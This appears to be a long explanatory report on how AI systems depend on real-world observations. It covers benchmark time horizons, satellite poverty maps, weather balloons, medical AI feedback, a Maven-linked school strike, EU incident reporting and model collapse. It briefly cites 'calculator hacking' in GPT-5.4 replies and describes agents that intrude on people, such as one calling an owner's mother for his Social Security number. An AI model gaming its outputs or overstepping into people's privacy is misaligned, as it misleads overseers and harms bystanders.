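Equal increases in the time a task takes humans may not be equal increases in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

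Better baselines for long tasks are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $480,000 in wages at $150 an hour. Specialists' higher rates, failed attempts and recruiting could easily push the total past a million dollars.

METR has nevertheless added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A human baseline becomes less useful once a model matches the people tested, because the comparison then shows only that the model is at least as good as they are. To find out how much better it is, evaluators need harder tasks, more skilled people or a score that can rise above the human level.

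Many harder tasks have no answer that a program can check, so people have to score the work as well as provide the baseline. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

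Records of real work suggest that a time horizon measured on tidy tasks may not hold for untidy ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may arise because Naam converts a composite of benchmark scores into a time horizon instead of using METR's direct measurements, but it is hard to attribute a gap this large to the conversion alone. Some real requests may also have been impossible for anyone to fulfill, an objection Naam discusses. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not published similar figures.

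### A year of preparation for eight weeks of data

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for leading biology benchmarks. The post for METR puts the cost of the virology test on which o3 did well at $0.4 million and that of another benchmark, LAB-Bench, at $2.9 million. Benchmarks also need replacing once models beat them, often within months. According to the post, skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

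Time is the harder problem, because a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants gained access to two of them partway through, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

The post therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies can run on every model. For this, evaluators would have to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, and a trial of one model gives them only one data point. Testing several models in the same trial would give them more and add little cost, since most of the costs are fixed, but dividing the participants among several models would shrink groups that were already too small.

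The proposal also assumes that a company can act on a result that arrives after release. The company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights anyone can download. Even for a model on its own servers, new safeguards may take months to build. The post advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed.

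## Which deployed systems depend on observations gathered in the field?

Many systems in daily use need field data for as long as they run, because the people and places they describe keep changing. If data collection stops, the system usually keeps running and its output looks as good as before, so people discover the errors only when they measure again.

### Poverty maps

Aid agencies use maps of wealth to decide where to send money, and in much of Africa those maps start with household interviews. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) ask households what they own. Researchers turn the answers into a score such as the International Wealth Index, which runs from 0 for a household with none of the listed assets to 100 for one with all of them, including a car, a flush toilet and at least three rooms. They then average the scores over a village or neighbourhood.

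In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict these averages from satellite images, using surveys of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 countries. The model receives daytime and night-time images of a square 6.7 kilometres wide. The images don't show household possessions such as televisions, so roofs, roads and lights serve as a proxy for wealth, and the model learns from the survey interviews how these features relate to it.

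The model explained 75% of the variation in wealth among neighbourhoods held back from training (R² = 0.75), which is close to the best published result. But its typical error is still half as large as the typical difference between neighbourhoods, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. A predicted range that contains the true score 90% of the time is usually about 29 points wide. Around the average score, that range runs from households with basic floors and few durable goods to households with televisions and refrigerators.

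Suppose an agency sends aid to every neighbourhood that scores 20 or less. If it relies on the model's single best estimate, it will wrongly exclude a fifth of the poor neighbourhoods. Pettersson and colleagues reduce this error by allowing the model to return no answer. They set aside some surveyed neighbourhoods, measure how far the true scores fall outside the model's predicted ranges, and adjust the ranges until the error rate is acceptable. Their own version adjusts the ranges separately for neighbourhoods above and below the poverty line.

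| Method | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly excluded (%) | Other neighbourhoods wrongly included (%) | Neighbourhoods classified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate | 20.1 | 13.3 | 100 |
| Model's unadjusted ranges | 2.7 | 0.4 | 46.5 |
| Standard adjustment | 0.9 | 0.0 | 34.0 |
| Separate adjustments | 5.0 | 5.0 | 69.3 |

The agency can then send interviewers to the 31% of neighbourhoods that the last method leaves undecided. In simulations covering 17 countries, a procedure like this delivered more aid per eligible recipient than either surveying or paying every neighbourhood. The error limits hold only if the surveyed neighbourhoods used for the adjustment resemble those where the agency applies the map. The limits are also averages, so errors could exceed them in some kinds of place. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) reports disparities between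 urban and rural areas. Pettersson and colleagues advise agencies to budget for a small, recent survey in each region and to repeat it as conditions change.

### Places and years without interviews

In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) tested their model, Tempov, with and without survey interviews from the country it was mapping. With local surveys, it reached an R² of 0.64. Without them, its predictions still had a squared correlation of more than 0.65 with the survey results, but the absolute levels were less reliable. A squared correlation is unaffected by errors that are the same everywhere. If a model scores every village 15 points too high, it still ranks them correctly, but a programme using those scores with a fixed poverty line will turn away many people it should help.

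Old interview data may also not reflect current conditions. Zheng and colleagues compared censuses taken ten years apart and found that in Malawi, the earlier wealth figures explained 42% of the variation in the later ones. In Mozambique the R² was −0.71, meaning the old figures predicted each place's wealth less accurately than the new national average did. Tempov predicted the later figures more accurately by applying what it had learned from old surveys to new images. Its accuracy fell when those surveys were sparse, but adding 5% of the new census data restored it.

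Changes in wealth are harder to predict than levels. Tempov explained 69% of the variation in ten-year changes in Malawi when it had full censuses from both years, but 31% when it had only 5% of the earlier one. This matters for Zheng and colleagues' map of Africa in 2025, because the latest surveys in its training data date from 2011 for Angola and 2014 for Chad. Checking whether the map is right about either country would take new interviews.

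Some of the models' apparent error comes from the surveys. According to *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development* (2020), surveys typically reach only 10 to 20 households in each cluster, so a cluster's average is itself an estimate. The DHS also shifts the recorded locations by up to several kilometres to protect privacy. The maps may therefore be somewhat more accurate than their scores suggest, though measuring the difference would require more thorough surveys.

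### The loss of American funding

The United States had supported more than 400 Demographic and Health Surveys in over 90 countries before it terminated the programme on 24 February 2025, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that the decision ended a $236.8 million contract and halted more than two dozen active surveys.

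The programme survived in a smaller form. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) describes a $39 million grant from the Gates Foundation and $4 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies. By May 2026, 15 surveys were under way, and the programme had released six new data sets in six months. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and the foundation has had little success attracting other donors.

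Health statistics depend on these interviews even more directly than the satellite maps do. In many poor countries, many births and deaths go unregistered, so interviewers ask women about the children they have had and which have died. PRB reports that the DHS supplied 57% of the data on under-five deaths that the United Nations used for the least developed countries in its 2024 population estimates. For some countries, it supplied 80% to 90% of all the data.

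If interviewing stopped, a model could still produce a new map every year from new satellite images, but it would be hard to tell from the map alone whether it was wrong. The programme's managers are also developing an AI tool that drafts a survey's final report. Its draft for Lesotho was 86% accurate when compared with the real report, which they had kept out of its training data. The tool could save statisticians a lot of work, but it still needs tables compiled from people's answers to the survey.

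### Weather balloons

Most AI weather models learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. At each step, a physics-based model forecasts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and software then corrects the forecast using whatever the instruments recorded. For a single temperature, the corrected value is

x = f + k(y − f), where k = s_f² / (s_f² + s_y²)

Here f is the forecast, y is the measurement, and s_f and s_y are their typical errors. Suppose the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a balloon measures 13°C with a typical error of 1°C. Then k is 0.8 and the reanalysis records 12.4°C. Without the balloon, the reanalysis records 10°C, and an AI model trained on it learns the wrong temperature.

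Researchers often test AI models against reanalysis as well. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) examines how four such models respond to new observations, using the kind of reanalysis each model trained on as the truth. That suits its purpose, but such a test cannot reveal errors the model learned from the reanalysis. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) adds a more independent check by comparing a Google model's forecasts with readings from airport weather stations that the developers kept out of its training data.

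These observations vary in how much they depend on people in the field. Satellites need nobody on site, and automatic ground stations need people only for installation and maintenance. Balloons usually need a crew to fill and release them, though machines do this at some sites. NOAA's *Upper Air Observations* explains that the balloon carries a radiosonde, a small package of instruments that measures temperature, pressure and humidity as it rises. Sites with crews therefore need people to launch the instruments, but not to take the measurements.

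A balloon-borne radiosonde measures the temperature at each height directly, while software has to work it out from the radiation a satellite detects from a thick layer of air. Naakka et al. (2019) note that meteorologists also use radiosondes to check forecasts and to correct biases in satellite and aircraft data, so losing balloons can make those data less reliable too. CIMSS's *When upper air soundings are missing* recommends satellite temperature and moisture profiles as a partial substitute.

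Studies differ on which source matters most. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) examined an AI model that learns directly from observations and found that satellite microwave sounders reduced global forecast error the most. But to predict the temperature at a given height, the model relied mainly on radiosonde (weather balloon) readings from that height. ARLnow's *Morning Poll* cites a NASA analysis in which balloons reduced errors in 24-hour forecasts more than any single satellite instrument. Both findings could be right, since several satellites carry microwave sounders and the ranking depends on which forecasts researchers score.

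### What happens when the balloons stop

Researchers measure the effect of losing weather balloons by running a forecasting system twice, with and without the balloons' data. In January 2015, Russia cut its launches from two a day to one to save money. *Global radiosonde network under pressure* (Ingleby, Rodwell and Isaksen) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts detected the drop and tested its effects. In the centre's trials for the cooler months, two-day forecasts of pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere became 4% to 10% less accurate over Russia, and temperature forecasts lower down became about 3% less accurate. In longer forecasts, the errors spread east and eventually affected the whole Northern Hemisphere.

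These are large effects for one change to the network, but they may not apply to countries with more observations of other kinds. Few aircraft report measurements from the lower atmosphere over Russia, so forecasters there depend heavily on balloons. When staff shortages began to reduce American launches, *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?* (Mass, 2025) predicted very little harm. Only about ten of the 92 American sites had reduced or stopped launches at that point, and other instruments now supply most of the data.

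The gaps later grew. Gerard (2026), in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*, reports that large parts of the central and western United States went without the standard morning balloon launch for months, though some sites launched later in the day. Normal launches resumed outside Alaska on 1 November 2026. Gerard calls the evidence on how this affected weather models mixed and thinks the effect probably varies between models, but many meteorologists told him they had lost confidence in the models' analyses.

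Members of Congress have blamed the missing balloon launches for a late tornado watch. In a July letter from Rep. Amo's office (2026), they note that nobody had launched balloons upstream of eastern Kansas before tornadoes struck the Kansas City area on 13 April, and that the National Weather Service issued its watch only 30 minutes before the first tornado touched down. The weather service denies that the missing launches have made its forecasts worse. A single storm can't settle the dispute, because nobody knows when forecasters would have issued the watch with the balloon data, and rerunning that day's forecasts can't show this because the readings were never taken.

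Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right about rain, so large errors are easy to detect, but a 3% loss of accuracy is hidden by ordinary day-to-day variation. Without weather balloons, forecasters also lose the most direct check on their forecasts for the air several kilometres up.

### Biopsies and warnings

Medical AI depends on clinical results that come after the model's output. A model marks a suspicious area on a scan, a doctor takes a tissue sample, and a pathologist decides whether the tissue is cancerous. For patients who don't have a biopsy, the answer may come from a follow-up appointment a year later or from a cancer registry. The hospital compares these results with the model's output to see how well the model works, and a developer may use them to train the next version.

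The model influences who gets a biopsy, which can distort this comparison. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The model flags 80 of them, along with 90 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy everyone the model flags and a tenth of the rest, and find 2 of the 20 cancers it missed. The hospital's records contain 82 cancers, 80 of which the model flagged, so it appears to detect 98% of cancers when it actually detects 80%.

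If doctors picked unflagged patients for biopsy at random, an analyst can correct the figure by counting each of the 2 missed cancers ten times. But doctors usually pick the patients who worry them, so this correction can fail. Following all the patients for several years is more reliable but slow, and some patients move away or die of something else. If a hospital stopped both biopsying and following up unflagged patients, the model would appear to detect every cancer.

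Warnings create a different problem, because a successful warning can prevent the event it predicted and so lower the model's measured performance. Suppose a model flags 100 of the 1,000 patients on a set of wards as likely to deteriorate. Without extra treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate, as would 18 of the other 900, so the model would identify 40 of 58 cases, or 69%. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent half of the 40 cases, the records will show 20 cases among flagged patients and 18 among the others, and the model will appear to identify only 53%.

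Retraining the model on these records could harm patients. The new version would learn that such patients usually recover, but not that they recovered because someone treated them, so it might stop warning about them. Recording the treatment helps only if the data include enough similar patients who did not receive it.

The bias can also run the other way. Researchers often identify sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, partly from orders for antibiotics and blood tests. A sepsis warning prompts doctors to place those orders, so it can help create the record that confirms it. The best remedy for both problems is to run the model on every ward, hide its warnings from staff on some randomly chosen wards, and compare the two groups. A hospital can justify this while it is unsure whether the warnings help. Once it knows they do, hiding them becomes hard to defend, and the hospital loses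 its least biased source of ground truth.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began, a strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that it killed at least 123 children. The deaths are well established, but accounts of the cause come from US officials speaking to the press.

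According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays American reports, Pentagon investigators blamed poor intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI for the attack on an Iranian primary school. The military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

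The same officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that combines battlefield intelligence. Some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The officials and Palantir could both be right if Maven correctly displayed a database that was wrong.

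The public cannot check any of this. Lawmakers had demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the strike by July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. It is also unclear what Maven showed about the site and who approved it as a target.

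If the officials' account is accurate, someone had made the right observation seven years before the strike, and collecting more data would not have helped unless it reached the people choosing targets. Software cannot flag a conflict between two records when it has access to only one. But it could show when someone last confirmed what a building was used for, and commanders could require a new check before a strike, which might catch an error before it kills people.

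### Incident reporting in Europe

The EU's AI Act tries to get information about failures back to the companies that can correct them. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 72 requires the provider, usually the developer, to plan its monitoring, actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and check that the system still complies with the Act. The data can come from the organisations using the system or from other sources. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

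Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident to the authorities in the country where it happened as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate.

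These deadlines don't help with failures that nobody notices. A patient and her doctor may put a cancer that a model missed down to bad luck, and a family that a poverty map excluded may never learn that the map existed. Such cases come to light only if the provider looks for them under Article 72, which gives it considerable freedom over how to look. A provider that monitors only complaints will find and report few of them.

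The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is confusing. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so on paper they appear to have kept their original date of 2 August 2026.

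But section 1 of Chapter III also contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply, Articles 72 and 73 cover no systems. So the duties probably begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* likewise treats monitoring and incident reporting as part of the delayed regime. Production data from chatbots could provide similar evidence of failures, but most chatbots are not high-risk under the Act.

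### Agents that hire observers

All these systems rely on institutions that decided in advance what to observe. An AI agent that needs a fact nobody planned to collect can now pay someone to find it. Bhatt describes RentAHuman, a start-up that lets agents book people for jobs such as photographing a school building to document its condition, or visiting a new restaurant and reporting on the food. The person sends back a photograph or a description, and the agent uses it to decide what to do next.

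An AI agent can base a long series of actions on one photograph. In a car insurance claim, it might use the customer's pictures to estimate the damage and look for fraud without asking her anything else. If the pictures are old or show another car, every later step relies on false evidence. Strangers paid per job also have a reason to work quickly, and the agent often has nothing to compare their answers with. Paying a second person to look would make some errors easier to catch but double the human work.

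Bhatt worries mainly about the burden agents place on the people they ask. Each request takes time and attention and may intrude on someone's privacy, yet asking a person is almost always the safest option for the agent. The off-switch game also leaves out this burden. When the robot is nearly certain that its action will help, even a small burden on the human would outweigh the benefit of asking.

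Many of those people never agreed to take part. One user's agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. Bhatt imagines an agent that needs its owner's Social Security number while he is in a meeting. It infers from his messages that his mother has the number and usually answers the phone, so it calls her. People who respond quickly and reliably will get the most requests, and anyone who breaks into the agent can ask them for things too.

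He proposes that agents log every request they make to a person, recording whom they asked, what they asked and what they did with the answer, so that auditors can inspect the log as they would financial records. Auditors could also use the log to check the agent's work, by finding decisions that rested on a single photograph from a stranger and tracing every decision that used an observation later found to be false. But a detailed log would also record other people's lives, so it would need protection of its own.

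Bhatt also suggests capping the number of requests an agent can make each hour, as software services already do with automated requests. This would force an agent to save its questions for what matters most. The limit would work better if it also capped the requests each person receives, since ten agents could all stay within their limits and still overwhelm the same nurse. Under a strict cap, an agent that has used up its questions may guess. Designers could make it stop and wait instead when a wrong guess would do serious harm.

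Bhatt wants people who take such jobs for money to get a minimum rate of pay, be told clearly that an AI agent is giving the instructions, and have the right to refuse unsafe or intrusive tasks. He would also keep the agent's developer responsible for a decision even after somebody has approved it. Otherwise a company could shift the blame onto the people it hires to make observations.

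## What happens when models are trained on their own output?

Generating text with a model is much cheaper than collecting observations in the field, so developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. They also collect some of this text unintentionally from the web. By the data processing inequality, it adds no information about the world beyond what went into the model that wrote it. Training on it can also destroy information. Over several generations, models may become less accurate or less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

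### The simplest case

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of n people, fits a normal distribution to them and throws the measurements away. She draws n heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. Each sample clusters slightly more tightly around its own average than around the average of the curve it came from, so the measured spread tends to come out too small. If she calculates the variance by dividing by n, its expected value after t rounds is

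E[σ_t²] = σ₀² × ((n − 1)/n)^t

where σ₀² is the variance of the first curve. With n = 100, each round removes 1% on average, and about 37% is left after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 corrects this bias, so the expected variance stays constant over any number of rounds (Ott, 2025, *Context Collapse*). In almost every individual run, though, the variance still falls towards zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but gains and losses of the same percentage don't cancel. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. After 100 rounds with n = 100, the median run has about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the individual run is what matters for language models, because a developer can afford to train only one sequence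 of them.

Larger samples slow the loss. If the researcher doubles the sample every round, starting from 100, she keeps about 98% of the expected variance indefinitely, even when dividing by n. Ott shows that in settings this simple, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the researcher keeps the old data.

### Rare events disappear first

Suppose one chatbot conversation in 1,000 contains a certain failure, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly generates 1,000 conversations. The chance that none of them contains the failure is

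(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If this data set contains no examples of the failure, a new model that copies its proportions will never produce the failure, and neither will any model trained on that model's output. The chance that the failure has vanished rises to about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. With a larger data set, the same problem affects rarer events. An event that happens once in a million conversations is just as likely to vanish when each round generates a million conversations.

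A real language model gives some probability to things it has never seen, so it might still produce the failure occasionally. But its training data would no longer contain any evidence of how often the failure should occur.

Many of the failures that matter in oversight are about this rare. Calculator hacking, for instance, occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Even if a generator reproduced that rate exactly, a set of 1,000 generated conversations would contain no example about 70% of the time, and a developer would then have none for training a detector. The loss would barely change average scores, because a model that mishandles one extra case in 1,000 loses only a tenth of a percentage point.

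### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, published in Nature as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of real Wikipedia articles. This cut the model's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text, from 115 to 34.

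The trained model then read each block of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) in the articles and wrote the next 64. This produced an artificial data set as large as the original. The researchers trained the next model on it, had that model write another, and continued for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

Models trained on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse than the model trained on real articles. They still did far better than the untrained model, which scored 115, so they had kept much of what the original model learned from the articles. Later generations produced more of the text that the original model considered likely, but also some strange passages that it would never have produced. For example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

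In another version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. The retained data is the most likely explanation, but these models also made ten passes through their data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping that data.

The text generation method probably made the collapse worse. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it tends to drop unusual wording even when the model has learned it. They also tried penalising repetition, but the models then did even worse.

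Their mathematical argument covers the harshest case, in which every generation learns only from the newest model's output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changed one symbol in the paper to make this assumption clear. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar result with a simple statistical model of language. In that model, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse, while the outcome of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data depends on how much is synthetic.

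### Keeping the old data

A company still has its real data after training a model on them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two methods: replacing the data in each round, and accumulating them so that each model trains on the real data and everything generated since.

A simple average shows why accumulation helps. Suppose a developer estimates a quantity by averaging all the data so far. The first batch is real. Each later batch comes from a model that reproduces the latest estimate with some new sampling error. In round t, the new batch makes up 1/t of the data, so

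estimate_t = estimate_(t−1) + error_t / t

The errors are independent, so their variances add. If each error has variance s², the variance of the estimate after t rounds is

s² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If the developer keeps only the newest batch, every error counts in full and the variance grows to t × s². The calculation is a special case of a result in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026).

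Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for linear regression, where the first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Here σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of data points per round. Replacing the data multiplies this error by the number of rounds, but accumulating the data multiplies it by at most π²/6. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound to a large family of statistical models. If a developer discards the real data but generates a larger synthetic set each round, the error grows slowly but without limit.

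| Round | Error when replacing data | Error with a growing, fully synthetic set | Error when accumulating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Test error rose over the generations when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows how well models preserve a starting data set rather than how well they preserve human writing. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules also held steady when data accumulated.

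Image models that generated faces did less well. Their error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and the faces became less varied. The faces still differed in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. For oversight, this loss of less common features matters more than the average error.

A bounded error can also be larger than the error without any synthetic data. In the averaging example, the developer would do better to ignore the synthetic batches and keep the first estimate, which has a variance of s² rather than 1.64 s². A hundred real batches would have cut the variance to s²/100.

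Developers usually keep collecting some real data. Amin and colleagues calculate what happens when a fixed share of every new batch is synthetic and nobody can tell which share. If the synthetic share is less than half, the variance falls in proportion to 1/t, as it would with real data, though from a higher level. Above half, the variance falls much more slowly. With 90% synthetic data, halving it eventually takes about 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many for real data.

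The same threshold appears in a classification problem. When a model produced more than half of the new labels itself, choosing the rule that best fits all the data can stop improving the model. Amin and colleagues prove that other algorithms still learn the right rule, but their proof doesn't consider how much computation those algorithms need.

### A small share of synthetic data

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached the more pessimistic conclusion that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can stop improving the model. They assume that the synthetic data is wrong in a consistent direction and that its share stays the same as the data set grows.

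Suppose a developer estimates an average whose true value is 10, but a share p of the data is synthetic and averages 12. As the dataset grows with p fixed, the estimate approaches 10 + 2p, so its expected squared error never falls below 4p². In the regression problem that Dohmatob and colleagues analyse, the extra error also grows with the square of the synthetic share when data are plentiful.

Because of the square, a small share of synthetic data does little harm until the data set is very large. With 1% synthetic data, the estimate settles at 10.02, and this bias exceeds the random error only beyond 250,000 data points. With 30%, the estimate settles at 10.6, and the bias exceeds the random error beyond about 280 points. A claim that 1% of synthetic data can halt improvement may therefore be correct but matter little to a developer who uses far fewer than 250,000 data points.

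The disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues comes largely from different assumptions and questions. In their regression model, each generation adds random error, which partly averages out, and they ask whether the total error grows without limit over many rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a single round with a systematic error, which never averages out, and ask whether more data would bring the error to zero. Both results can hold because error can stop growing without reaching zero.

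The synthetic data determine which assumption fits real training. More output from other models may help cancel the errors if a model gets many facts slightly wrong in unrelated directions, but it won't if every model overuses the same stock phrases or repeats the same misconception. Dohmatob and colleagues find that reweighting the data doesn't solve the problem unless it removes nearly all the synthetic data. They also find that poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, although this can reverse once a model is very large relative to its data.

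### Eight meanings of collapse

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Three are based on average error, which must rise catastrophically, rise at all or grow without limit, depending on the definition. Another three are based on lost variety, where variance shrinks to zero, distinct groups merge or disappear, or rare cases are lost. In the last two, the model produces things that the real data could never contain, or gains less than expected from additional data.

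In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

For the normal distribution, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original grows without limit and that the variance shrinks to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance shrinks, as readers might assume. With 100 samples per round, the mean has typically drifted by one original standard deviation after 100 rounds.

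Schaeffer and colleagues judge each study's results by how closely it resembles the training of large models, in which developers keep real data, improve their filters and collect more data each time. They don't expect average error to rise catastrophically, but they expect models to lose some rare data and cannot say how much or how fast. Two of the four researchers also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are not neutral, but the assumption they criticise most, that developers delete all their old data, is plainly unrealistic.

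They also estimate how long it would take to reach total collapse, where a model produces only a single output. The time grows in proportion to the amount of data. Because the world has roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, even with full replacement. But an event that appears about once in each data set will probably vanish within a few rounds of replacement, whatever the size of the set.

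Later experiments have therefore looked beyond averages. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures. Early generations of the model produced new images, but later ones increasingly copied their training data. The number of training images stayed the same, but the images formed tighter clusters, so each set contained less information and was easier to memorise. Starting with a larger set of images delayed the shift towards copying.

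Training on synthetic data can make a language model's skills more uneven. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data and estimated its skills on school mathematics problems. The model improved at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak skills such as algebra and scheduling. A developer who looked only at the overall score could mistake this for a small improvement or no change. The individual skill estimates are uncertain because they come from a statistical model that relies partly on another language model's labels for the problems.

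### Adding an outside check

Developers usually discard a model's poor output before training on the rest. The checker might be a person, a stronger model or a program that runs the generated code. If the check uses information the model lacks, the selection adds information to the training data.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct and 8 wrong, so 87% of the accepted answers are correct. If the next model reproduces this mix of correct and wrong answers and the developer repeats the process, the share rises to 97% and then 99%. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, but a model can learn a great deal from thousands of them.

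Now suppose the checker is wrong about the question, so it accepts 90% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones. The share of correct answers falls from 60% to 25%, then 7%, then 2%, by which point the model almost always repeats the checker's mistake.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear regression. The verifier has a range of plausible answers, which is imperfect, and checks only whether each synthetic data point is consistent with that range. Filtering reduces random error, but it also pulls the model towards the centre of the verifier's range, which the model reaches after enough rounds. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up.

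Verification therefore helps most when the model has little real data. If the truth is 10, the verifier's best guess is 10.5 and the model's estimate is 12, training on data the verifier accepts will bring the model closer to the truth. If the model has enough real data to estimate 10.1, the same training will eventually make its estimate worse. Yi and colleagues conclude that early gains level off, and may reverse, unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

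They demonstrate the gains with handwritten digits. An image model trained on only 500 real examples produced blurry digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by a verifier, it produced sharp digits that looked comparable to those of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits deteriorated badly and lost their variety. The verifier supplied information that the model had not learned from the 500 images.

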